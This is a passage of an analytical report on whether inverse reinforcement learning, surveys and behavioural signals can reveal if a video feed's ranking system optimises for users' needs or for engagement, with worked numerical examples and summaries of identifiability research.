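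The paper describes the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, which is a serious problem for anyone judging a feed. Suppose the feed shows the reminder at 1 a.m. Its reward might include the user's sleep, or it might count only minutes watched, if a rested user watches 40 more minutes tomorrow. With γ at 0.9, those 40 minutes are worth 36 minutes tonight, more than the 29 the feed gives up. In the earlier comparison of three feeds, only the need-serving one showed the reminder, but that holds only if the other two count nothing beyond the current clip. Many IRL methods tacitly assume an agent this short-sighted.

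### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. They call these changes invariances. Besides potential shaping, they define S′-redistribution, which moves reward between outcomes of the same action while keeping the average constant.

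For example, suppose half the users who are shown a certain clip finish it and the other half swipe it away. The average reward for showing the clip is 5 if finishing is worth 10 and swiping 0, if finishing is worth 0 and swiping 10, or if both are worth 5. We therefore can't tell from the feed's choices which outcome is rewarded.

In the standard model of a noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational) agent, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after that action and β controls how consistently the agent picks the better action. The table gives the main results for unlimited data.

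| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Choices of an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for events that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons between complete histories | Shaping that gives every starting situation the same potential, and rewards for events that are never reached |
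| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

Noise in a system's choices makes them more informative. If a feed always picks cooking over comedy, an observer learns only that cooking scores higher. If it picks cooking 70% of the time, the log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85, also measure how much higher, because a wider gap would make comedy rarer.

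This works only if the noise depends on the gap between scores. A feed might instead show a randomly chosen clip 5% of the time, whatever the scores, to learn about users' tastes. Its choices would look noisy but carry no information about how close the scores were. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise.

The comparisons in the third row nearly determine the reward, but an engagement log contains no such comparisons. Developers collect them by showing a person two examples of behaviour and asking which is better, so the answers are evidence about that person's reward function. To get equivalent data about a feed, an observer would need the ranking software to score whole sessions on request. Combining several sources can also help when each resolves an ambiguity that the others don't, though Skalse and colleagues find that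 most sources have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

These results all assume that the observer has the right planner. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the planner is wrong, using two tests of whether an inferred reward is good enough. An inferred reward passes the easier test if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the harder test if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward.

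The noisily rational model passes the easier test whenever the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. On the harder test, it tolerates a wrong value of β but no other error. The model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error on either test. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) summarises these results in plain language, calling the optimal model "highly sensitive" and the noisily rational one robust to at least moderate errors.

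A simple ranking algorithm with some exploration might meet the condition for the easier test, but business rules can violate that condition. For example, an observer who didn't know about the Chinese platform's bedtime campaign could mistake the campaign's ranking bonus for a lasting part of the feed's objective.

Errors about the environment, or about how the agent discounts the future, are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, which they regard as very large. A tiny error about the environment, such as how users respond to clips, can have the same effect.

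The 1 a.m. example helps explain why. If the potential of "awake" is changed from −100 to −4,000, an episode earns 430 and the reminder earns 4,001. With γ at 0.9, showing episodes indefinitely is worth 4,300, more than the reminder's 4,001. An observer who assumed 0.9 would therefore accept these rewards as an explanation for a night of episodes. But if γ is really 0.89, the episodes are worth 430/0.11, or about 3,909, and a feed with these rewards would have shown the reminder.

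The theorems describe the worst case among all mathematically possible rewards, and an observer can do better by considering only plausible ones. An engineer is unlikely, for example, to write a reward of 4,001 for a bedtime reminder. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can ruin the inference, but they note that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they think are unlikely in practice. The theorems do rule out a general method that reliably infers a feed's objective from its behaviour without further assumptions.

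The observer may also be wrong about the form that discounting takes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers agents that don't multiply by the same γ at every step. One kind, the "bounded planner", gives full weight to rewards up to some horizon and none to later ones. A feed that maximises viewing over the next seven days would be an example. Another kind discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which seems to describe people better than exponential discounting does.

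Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. In the paper's example, with k = 1, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the results. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. With the same reward function, one person can buy the membership and stick to the plan, another can buy it and go home, and a third can foresee going home and never buy it.

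Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three kinds of agent, behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to predict what the agent would do under a different form of discounting. This holds in nearly every environment if the two forms already differ at the first step. The result limits what can be inferred about users as well as feeds. For example, a late-night viewer's watching history would not be enough to calculate what they would choose if they gave tomorrow its proper weight, even with the correct model of their impatience.

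### Which ambiguities matter

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four situations are the same incentives in different units. They lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so it doesn't matter which is "true". Rewarding minutes watched is equivalent to rewarding seconds watched for the same reason.

Whether potential shaping and S′-redistribution are harmless depends on the observer's goal. They matter little to someone who wants to build a copy of the feed for the same users. Skalse and Abate prove that if the feed is noisily rational and the environment and discounting stay the same, every reward that fits its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as its true reward.

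An observer looking for a proxy, however, needs to know what the feed would do if what engages users no longer matched what they need. That involves a change in how users respond, which the guarantee does not cover. In the earlier example, suppose 80% of users finish the clip instead of 50%. A feed with a reward of 10 for finishing now scores the clip at 8, and a feed with a reward of 10 for swiping scores it at 2. The two feeds previously made identical choices, but the first will now promote the clip and the second may rank it low. Skalse and Abate show that rewards which fit the same behaviour equally well can disagree completely after even a slight change in the environment.

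Amin and Singh call this second kind of ambiguity "experimental" because observing the same agent in a new environment can reduce it. For a feed, the most important ambiguity in a log from a single environment arises when need and engagement always favour the same clip. An observer then cannot tell from the choices which one the feed is optimising for.

### A feed with two features

An observer can infer little about the reward without restricting the possibilities. A standard restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does for tasks such as driving. Let the features here be engagement and need. Suppose also that the feed picks between two clips at a time based only on the immediate reward, which removes the problem of potential shaping.

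Write dE for how much more engaging the first clip is than the second, and dN for how much better it serves the user's need. The log-odds that the feed shows the first clip are

b(wE·dE + wN·dN),

where wE and wN are the weights on the two features and b plays the same role as β. A pure engagement-seeker has weights (1, 0) and a pure need-server has weights (0, 1).

An observer can recover only the products b·wE and b·wN from the choices, but this is harmless because it affects only the units. If the two features are perfectly correlated and measured on the same scale, dN always equals dE. The log-odds then become b(wE + wN)dE, and only the sum of the weights is identifiable. Weights (wE, wN) of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) all give the same choice frequencies, even though a feed with the last pair works against need.

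If the correlation is less than perfect, the choices carry some information, and the amount can be estimated. For a given pair of clips, the engagement-seeker's log-odds are b·dE and the need-server's are b·dN. The standard measure of how well one observation separates two hypotheses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the observation shifts the logarithm of the odds between them towards the true hypothesis. It is measured in nats, and moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

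When both hypotheses give probabilities fairly close to one half, the divergence is roughly the squared difference in log-odds divided by 8. If dE and dN each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r, then (dE − dN)² averages 2(1 − r). Each choice is therefore worth about

b² × 2(1 − r)/8 = b²(1 − r)/4 nats.

With b = 1 this gives the following.

| Correlation r | Nats per choice | Choices needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
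|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 184 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 1,840 |
| 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates made for this report, not published results. With b = 1, many choices are not close to fifty-fifty, which raises the number of choices needed by perhaps a fifth. The number needed in a real log might also be higher or lower by chance. If a feed's choices depend only weakly on its scores, many more are needed, because the information falls with the square of b.

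Even so, sample size is seldom the obstacle on a large platform. At the Chinese platform's rate of about 400 videos a day, one person's feed would supply 1,840 choices in less than five days. If the correlation were as high as 0.9999, the observer would need about 184,000 choices, which the feeds of 460 such users would supply in a day.

### Need is not in the log

The calculation assumed that the observer knows dN for every pair of clips. An engagement log has no need scores, so the observer has to estimate them. If the observer estimates them from minutes watched, the estimates will be perfectly correlated with minutes watched, which is the case in the last row of the table.

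A more elaborate formula for need doesn't solve this. The observer might count only the first 20 minutes of a session, or add points for likes. The correlation with total minutes would then fall below 1, and a few thousand choices might show clearly which score the feed follows. But those choices would distinguish total minutes from capped minutes, or from minutes plus likes. The result would bear on need only if other evidence showed that the new score tracks need better than total minutes do.

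An independent measure of need, such as a survey, removes the perfect correlation, but random error in that measure can make a feed that optimises only for need appear to optimise mostly for engagement. Suppose the true correlation between engagement and need is 0.9, and the survey scores contain as much random error as real information. For such a feed, fitting the two-feature model with engagement and the survey scores gives estimated weights of roughly 0.76 on engagement and 0.23 on the survey (again worked out here, for small b).

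This happens because engagement is correlated with true need, so the estimate attributes to engagement some of the effect of need that the survey misses. The bias makes the company appear to value engagement more than it does, and collecting more choices would only make the wrong answer look more certain. To correct it, the observer has to measure how reliable the survey is, for example by giving it to some people twice.

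Total engagement also won't help much in distinguishing a feed that serves users' needs from one that maximises engagement. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, a policy designed with users' utility in mind gives them substantially more utility than the engagement-maximising policy does, with a minuscule loss of engagement.

Some individual choices are more useful than the totals. A choice carries no information when dE and dN are equal, as at 7 p.m. in the earlier example, when the cooking lesson was better on both counts. But if one clip is two standard deviations more engaging than the other and two standard deviations worse for the user, a single choice between them provides about 1.5 nats of evidence with b = 1. Three such choices give odds of nearly 100 to 1, which would take about 180 ordinary choices at a correlation of 0.9. If the features follow a normal distribution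 with that correlation, such a pair would practically never occur by chance, so an observer would have to search for unusual cases or create them.

### What an observer would need

To judge from a feed's choices whether it serves users' needs, an observer would need all of the following:

- The clips that the feed considered but didn't show. If the catalogue had no bedtime reminder at 1 a.m., then showing another episode is no evidence that the feed ranks episodes above sleep. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic for this kind of inference.
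- The data that the feed had about the user. Feeds choose on the basis of predictions, but a log records what happened afterwards. If a student has an exam at 8 a.m. and nothing in the feed's data indicates this, a badly timed episode doesn't show that the feed gives her sleep no weight.
- A model of the planner, including how much the feed explores at random and any business rules that override its scores.
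- The horizon over which the feed adds up rewards. A feed that counts tomorrow's minutes may send people to bed for the sake of engagement.
- A measure of need that doesn't come from engagement, along with some idea of how large its errors are.
- Cases in which need and engagement favour different clips.

An ordinary engagement log lacks nearly all of this. It may well contain cases where need and engagement diverge, but the observer can't pick them out without a measure of need. The company usually has the candidate list, the feed's inputs and the ranking rules, so an outsider who could get those would mainly be left with measuring need.

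The observer must also fix the planner in advance. If they infer the planner and the reward together, many more combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour.

### Why it is easier to reject "serves needs" than to confirm it

Amin and Singh describe IRL as narrowing a set of possible rewards. Each observed policy rules out the rewards under which it would not have been optimal, leaving only those that fit every policy observed so far. Given the assumptions, this refutes the excluded rewards but does not show which of the remaining ones is correct.

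Once the observer has a measure of need, "this feed serves needs" is a specific hypothesis that predicts a choice, or at least a likely choice, for every pair of clips. If the feed keeps showing episodes when the reminder is available and clearly better for the user, a handful of such choices is enough to reject the hypothesis.

To confirm the hypothesis, the observer would have to rule out every proxy that matches need in the cases observed. If the feed does show the reminder at 1 a.m., that is evidence against its maximising tonight's minutes. But it might still be maximising minutes over the next month, the chance that the user opens the app tomorrow, or the number of people who renew a subscription. Each new case in which need and one of these proxies differ can eliminate that proxy. But there is no complete list of proxies, and the observer can't tell from the log which ones are missing.

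By the same reasoning, an observer can reject some accusations against companies. The claim that a feed maximises the minutes users spend on it tonight is just as specific as the claim that it serves their needs, and just as easy to reject. The claim that it maximises some kind of engagement over some period is much harder to reject, because it covers so many reward functions.

Rejecting the hypothesis is also inconclusive, because the observer is testing it together with the other assumptions on the list. If a regulator concluded that a feed doesn't serve needs, the company could reply that the reminder wasn't among the candidates that night, that the survey was too noisy, or that the regulator had assumed too short a horizon. Better evidence could settle each of these factual questions. But even if the regulator were right on every point, the choices would show only that the feed doesn't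 follow the regulator's measure of need, which could be because it serves a proxy or because it is mistaken about needs.

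## Can an observer tell a wrong goal from a wrong model of the user?

Even if the regulator is right on every point and the feed plainly fails its users at 1 a.m., the company might still reply that it meant well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a platform that is intended to benefit its users but can still make them worse off because it treats what they consume as what they want.

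The way such a platform ranks clips can be exactly the way an engagement-seeker ranks them. Write E(x) for the minutes a feed expects someone to watch clip x, and N̂(x) for its estimate of how well x serves that person's need. If the feed calculates the estimate from expected minutes alone, using any strictly increasing function f, then

N̂(x) > N̂(y) exactly when E(x) > E(y).

The two rankings are therefore the same for every user and every catalogue, whatever the shape of f. Even if the company believed that the thirtieth minute does a viewer far less good than the first, its feed would still put the longest-watched clip on top.

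The shape of f does matter if the feed adds up scores over several clips. Suppose the feed estimates need as the square root of minutes watched, and must choose between a 30-minute episode followed by a 1-minute reminder, and two 12-minute cooking lessons. The episode and reminder have more total minutes (31 against 24), but the lessons have a higher total score (6.9 against 6.5). An observer who saw the feed pick the lessons would learn that it gives less weight to later minutes of a clip. But a company that cares only about advertising might design its feed to do the same, if viewers pay less attention to adverts late in a long video, so the observer still couldn't tell whether f stands for need or for money.

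### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about people, but the result applies equally to feeds. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner. The planner can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes any false beliefs and biases the agent has. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

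Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. A longer log wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. New environments needn't help either, although they can resolve the ambiguities that Amin and Singh call experimental.

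All of these pairs fit a feed that always shows the clip with the most expected minutes:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Shows that clip whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the feed does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the feed does, 0 for anything else |
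| Maximises reward, with accurate predictions of minutes | Minutes watched (the proxy-serving feed) |
| Maximises reward, but takes minutes for need | User need (the mistaken feed) |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. Those pairs fit any deterministic policy, so they explain nothing about this feed in particular.

The theorem also applies to the feed itself, which has to infer its users' rewards from their behaviour in order to help them. Without assumptions about how rational users are, some reward function that fits their behaviour will make the feed's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever the feed does.

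### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are close to the simplest possible in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

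They also prove that if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too and is about as simple, where −p does with R what p would do with −R. Simplicity therefore does little to distinguish a feed that aims to maximise minutes on the app from one that aims to minimise them but always picks the actions that serve that goal worst.

Their remaining claim, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account of a human has to specify every bias and its size, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. I find this less convincing than the theorems, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, but the reversed pair would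 still be about as simple as the sensible one.

Preferring simpler descriptions causes a different problem with feeds, because "maximise minutes" is shorter than "estimate need from minutes, then maximise the estimate". An observer who always chose the shorter description would conclude that every mistaken feed was proxy-serving, without any evidence about the company.

### Beliefs and goals trade off

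Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which opposite goals produce the same move. Alice holds a full house that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

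For the general case in economics, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that any belief can be paired with some utility function that leaves a person's choices unchanged. Suppose a feed treats a late episode as worth 8 points. That value could come from giving 10 points for a satisfied viewer and putting the chance of satisfaction at 80%, or from giving 40 points and putting the chance at 20%. The feed's choices would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the product of the two numbers.

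In the earlier example of 1,000 situations and 20 clips, a policy supplies 19,000 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's beliefs about what follows each clip add 20 million unknowns on top of the unknown rewards.

An observer can infer an agent's goal or its beliefs if the other is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred servers' beliefs about where to aim, with some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. This was possible because servers can safely be assumed to want to win. Economists more often fix the beliefs instead, by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would rule out a mistaken feed before anyone looked at the data, since a mistaken feed is by definition one with a wrong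 model of its users.

### How far do extra assumptions help?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

An observer of a feed can justify some of these assumptions with evidence from outside the log. Engineers test ranking software and would notice if it did the reverse of what they intended. This is a good reason to dismiss the idea that the feed is trying to keep people off the app, and few people would take the other degenerate pairs seriously either. But it doesn't help to distinguish the last two rows of the table. A company that wants to maximise minutes on the app and a company that mistakes those minutes for satisfaction are both believable, and the software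 of both works well.

Perhaps an observer could learn an agent's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that searched small grids for rewards. Some agents were short-sighted and others overconfident, for example. A neural network had to learn how the agents planned and use that to infer their rewards. Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agents were close to optimal or that the observer knew their rewards in some of the tasks.

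They scored each method by how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
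| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the bottom row was the best at predicting the agents' moves in new grids, even though it was nearly useless for finding their rewards. It predicted 72% of the unbiased agent's moves correctly, compared with 64% for the same method with the near-optimal start. An observer who chose between explanations by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at identifying the rewards.

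Steinhardt and Evans describe another way prediction can mislead. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring tasks correctly predicts their actions 99% of the time. A theory with the right goal could predict less accurately if it got small details wrong. Similarly, if need and engagement favour the same clip in 99 cases out of 100, an observer can be wrong about the feed's goal and still predict its choices almost as well.

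Applying Shah and colleagues' method to a company would require tasks in which its goal is not in dispute, and filtering scams might be one. If the company's scam filter also treated popular posts as trustworthy, it would be more plausible that the feed reflected an honest mistake. But the method assumes the same planner across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A company could easily know much more about fraud than about sleep.

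Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) comes closest to a formal model of the mistaken feed. In its model, each agent acts on the true reward weights plus its own error. If the weights are written as (engagement, need), a feed with a true goal of (0, 1) and an error of (1, −1) acts on (1, 0), exactly as an engagement-seeker would. Comparing many platforms would help if their errors were independent and cancelled out, but the errors probably aren't independent, since most platforms rely on the same kind of data.

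*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids modelling the errors. The observer sets a limit on how far from optimal the agent could be, and the method finds every reward function that fits within that limit. In the earlier table of clips, the mistaken feed collected 9 of the 14 available points of need (8 at 7 p.m. and 1 at 1 a.m.), a shortfall of 36%. An observer who allows a shortfall of 40% can't rule out that the feed pursues need, while one who allows only 30% can. The conclusion depends on how incompetent the observer thinks a well-meaning company could be, which the observer can't learn from the log.

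### When the difference matters

Users lose the same sleep whether the cause is a wrong goal or a wrong model of the user. A regulator that only needs to establish harm can ignore the distinction, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If a company's goal is the proxy, a better measure of users' needs will do little to change its behaviour unless someone also changes its incentives or requires it to use the measure.

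The distinction also matters for blame. Lange separates two duties that a developer of AI assistants owes its users. The duty of care requires competent and informed judgement, and the duty of loyalty forbids the developer from putting its own interests above the user's. Relying on satisfaction ratings, which track users' interests imperfectly, is at first a failure of competence. It can become a failure of loyalty if the developer knows that the ratings are misleading and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement.

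On this view, a company can't always defend itself by saying it believed in its metric. If the metric is tied to retention or revenue, the conflict of loyalty exists from the start, as it does for a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from. Lange's argument covers assistants that people use over long periods. He deliberately doesn't extend it to digital platforms in general, so it applies to a video feed only by analogy.

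### Showing the system that its proxy fails

Lange's account suggests testing the system by giving it good evidence that its proxy fails and seeing whether its choices change. A mistaken feed ranks clips by its estimate of what the user needs, so evidence about need should change the ranking. A proxy-serving feed ranks them by predicted engagement, so the same evidence should change the ranking only if it also changes the engagement predictions. One could test Alice the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could usually tell what she wants by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards.

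Evidence that distinguishes a wrong goal from a wrong model of the user has to come from outside the engagement log. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts, records that they buy the product, and infers that they like it. A feed with a wrong model of its users has the same problem, because the better it holds their attention, the more its engagement data seem to confirm that it is helping them.

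The evidence also has to be strong enough to change the choice of a feed with the right goal. Suppose a feed estimates that the late episode serves users better than the reminder by 5 points, with a standard error of 2. A survey finds the reminder better by 5 points, also with a standard error of 2. Weighing the two equally gives a difference of zero, so even a feed that aims only to meet users' needs has no reason to switch. With four times as many respondents, the survey's standard error falls to 1 and the combined estimate favours the reminder by 3 points. A failure to switch is evidence of a wrong goal only in the second case.

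Corrections are most informative when they reduce engagement. Search engines changed how they interpreted clicks after eye-tracking studies showed that a result's position affects clicks, but a company interested only in clicks would probably have done the same, because better results attract users. If a company accepts shorter sessions because a survey shows that people regret long ones, that is much better evidence of good faith. The evidence is weaker if a regulator is threatening a fine or the company expects rested users to watch more next month.

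Often an observer has to test the company rather than its software. If engineers chose minutes as the target because they believed minutes measured satisfaction, their code may be identical to that of a company that knowingly serves the proxy. The code has no estimate of users' needs to correct and takes no survey results as input, so the observer must show the evidence to the people who choose the target and give them time to act on it. If nothing changes, they may be protecting engagement, but they may also distrust the survey or have no better measure. With a language model, an experimenter can intervene more directly, for instance by giving the model different information about its grader.

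Theorem 1 still applies here, because it covers behaviour in every situation, including after a correction. A company that cared only about its reputation might respond to a correction just as a sincere one would. The test relies on the assumption that a system pursuing need will act on good evidence about need. This is much weaker than assuming full rationality, and without it, it is hard to say what "pursuing need" would mean.

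A company could also avoid failing the test by making sure it never sees the evidence. Lange's duty of care forbids this for developers of assistants, because it includes a duty to investigate. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it breaches this duty, even if its decisions turn out to be right.

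## Which further signals separate need from impulse?

Session lengths can't separate content A from content B, even though A gives the user 11.5 units of utility and B gives only 1. But platforms can also ask people how a session went, count how many come back, and track which buttons they press when something annoys them. Each of these signals is evidence of need only under a further assumption, and some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

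### Asking after the session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* proposes asking people how happy they are with the session they just finished and comparing their answers with the session's length. This assumes that each answer estimates, perhaps noisily, what the session was worth to the person's reflective self.

Write T for the length of a session and S for its utility. The user gives up W for every item but gets v only from items watched with interest, so

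E[S | T = t] = v × (expected number of items watched with interest, given t) − Wt.

A long session means either that interest lasted or that the impulsive self kept going, and the likelier explanation is whichever tends to last longer. Under the test in Theorem 5.1, if span q is greater than moreishness p, utility rises with session length once sessions are long enough, and if p is greater than q, it eventually falls. Short sessions can go against the trend, depending on whether v is more than 2W. If p and q are equal, utility rises with length exactly when v is more than 2W.

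The paper's formula gives these values for A (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) and B (q = 0.5, p = 0.8), with v = 3.5 and W = 1.

| Items in session | Expected utility, A | Expected utility, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 19.5 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | −10.7 |

B's utility peaks at three items and is negative at nine or more. On average, the user watches fewer than 2.7 items with interest in a B session, however long it lasts. With either kind of content, about 18% of sessions run to ten items or more, so it wouldn't take long to survey these informative sessions.

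The theorem describes one user and one kind of content. In pooled data, people who love an app may stay longest and also report the highest satisfaction. Satisfaction could then rise with session length across users even if it falls with session length for each user.

A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, viewing beyond that point averages one item for A and four for B. This excess depends only on p, so it measures moreishness directly. But it is a poor target to minimise, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing, and in the earlier example where value rises with moreishness, users are best off with one unwanted item per session.

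Ratings of single items help only if people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose, as Anwar and colleagues assume. The documentary and the gossip clip tied when the user chose between them. If the same user gives enrichment a weight of 0.8 when rating, the documentary gets 6.8 and the clip 3.2. If the user gives enrichment the same weight when rating as when choosing, the ratings also tie and add no information.

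### How well does engagement predict the answers?

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a one-question survey shown in a random share of viewing sessions each day. Users rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's earlier "interest heuristics" had a precision of 48.3%, so fewer than half the videos they identified as matching a user's interests did match by that user's own rating. They found 45.4% of the videos that did match, and their overall accuracy was 59.5%.

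These three figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics. Meta doesn't define the heuristics, so engagement signals may not be the only reason for their low accuracy.

Meta then trained a small model on the survey answers, with inputs that include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what users will do. Accuracy rose to 71.5% and the share of matching videos it found rose to 66.1%. Precision rose to 63.2%, so more than a third of the model's picks were still wrong. Behaviour therefore contained a good deal of information about interest that the heuristics had missed, and the model learned how to interpret it from the survey answers.

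In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Users probably got videos they found more interesting. But a company that cared only about engagement would have made the same change, so the change is weak evidence about what Meta is pursuing.

The wording of the question also matters. Someone hooked on a serial at 1 a.m. can truthfully answer that it matches her interests perfectly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and distinguishes it from questions about long-term interests or values because it captures the immediate quality of the experience. Asking about satisfaction gets closer to need than asking about interests, but an immediate answer can miss later regret. Each of B's impulsive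 items may be satisfying for the half-minute it lasts, and B may regret them only at the end of the session or the next morning.

Such survey answers are also scarce. Meta collects thousands a day, but ten or twenty people on the Chinese platform produce about as many data points by watching 400 videos each. Companies therefore use surveys mostly to interpret behavioural data, which is plentiful.

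### Anchoring behaviour to one clear signal

A platform might not need a survey if one kind of behaviour had a clear enough meaning. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, worked out the conditions and tried the idea on Twitter notifications. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and clicks, replies and retweets as evidence about it. One behaviour is the *anchor*, and the designer must already know how likely a user who shows it is to value the item. On Twitter they chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody does this on a notification they value.

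As a made-up example, suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of the total. All the presses fall on the unvalued half, so the rate there is 2%. If people press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, then about 0.1%/2%, or 5%, of the retweeted ones are unvalued and 95% are valued. This assumes that retweeting doesn't affect how often people press the button on notifications they don't value.

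The anchor has to meet three conditions:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button must differ between valued and unvalued items.
- Pressing it must not affect the other behaviours. This is plausible if it is the last thing people do with an item.
- A press must mean the same thing whatever led up to it, for example whether or not the user had opened the notification.

The designer must also specify which behaviours influence which others, and the results depend heavily on this choice. Milli and colleagues fitted one version in which clicking on or opening a notification has no effect on the chance of pressing "See less often", and another in which it does. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given each behaviour.

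| Behaviour | No effect on the button | Effect on the button |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Both columns use the same data and anchor, but lingering for 20 seconds is evidence against value in one and nearly conclusive evidence for it in the other. Milli and colleagues prefer the right-hand column for two reasons. People do press the button more often after opening a notification, presumably because they need to see what it is first. The results also match the researchers' expectation that almost any engagement should raise the probability above the starting value of 0.5. The observed pattern is a good reason, but relying on the expectation means assuming part of what an observer would want to find out.

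To estimate how people behave towards notifications they value and ones they don't, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They also assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. This assumption is harder to accept, because a test of whether the algorithm serves its users can't presuppose that it does. They call the method a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may attract more clicks for reasons other than value. They suggest comparing the inferred value with survey answers, but didn't do so in the paper.

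A button like this probably detects annoyance better than regret. A viewer absorbed in a serial has little reason to press "See less often" while it is playing. If she never presses it, the calculation above puts the share of unvalued episodes at zero, even if she regrets many of them the next morning.

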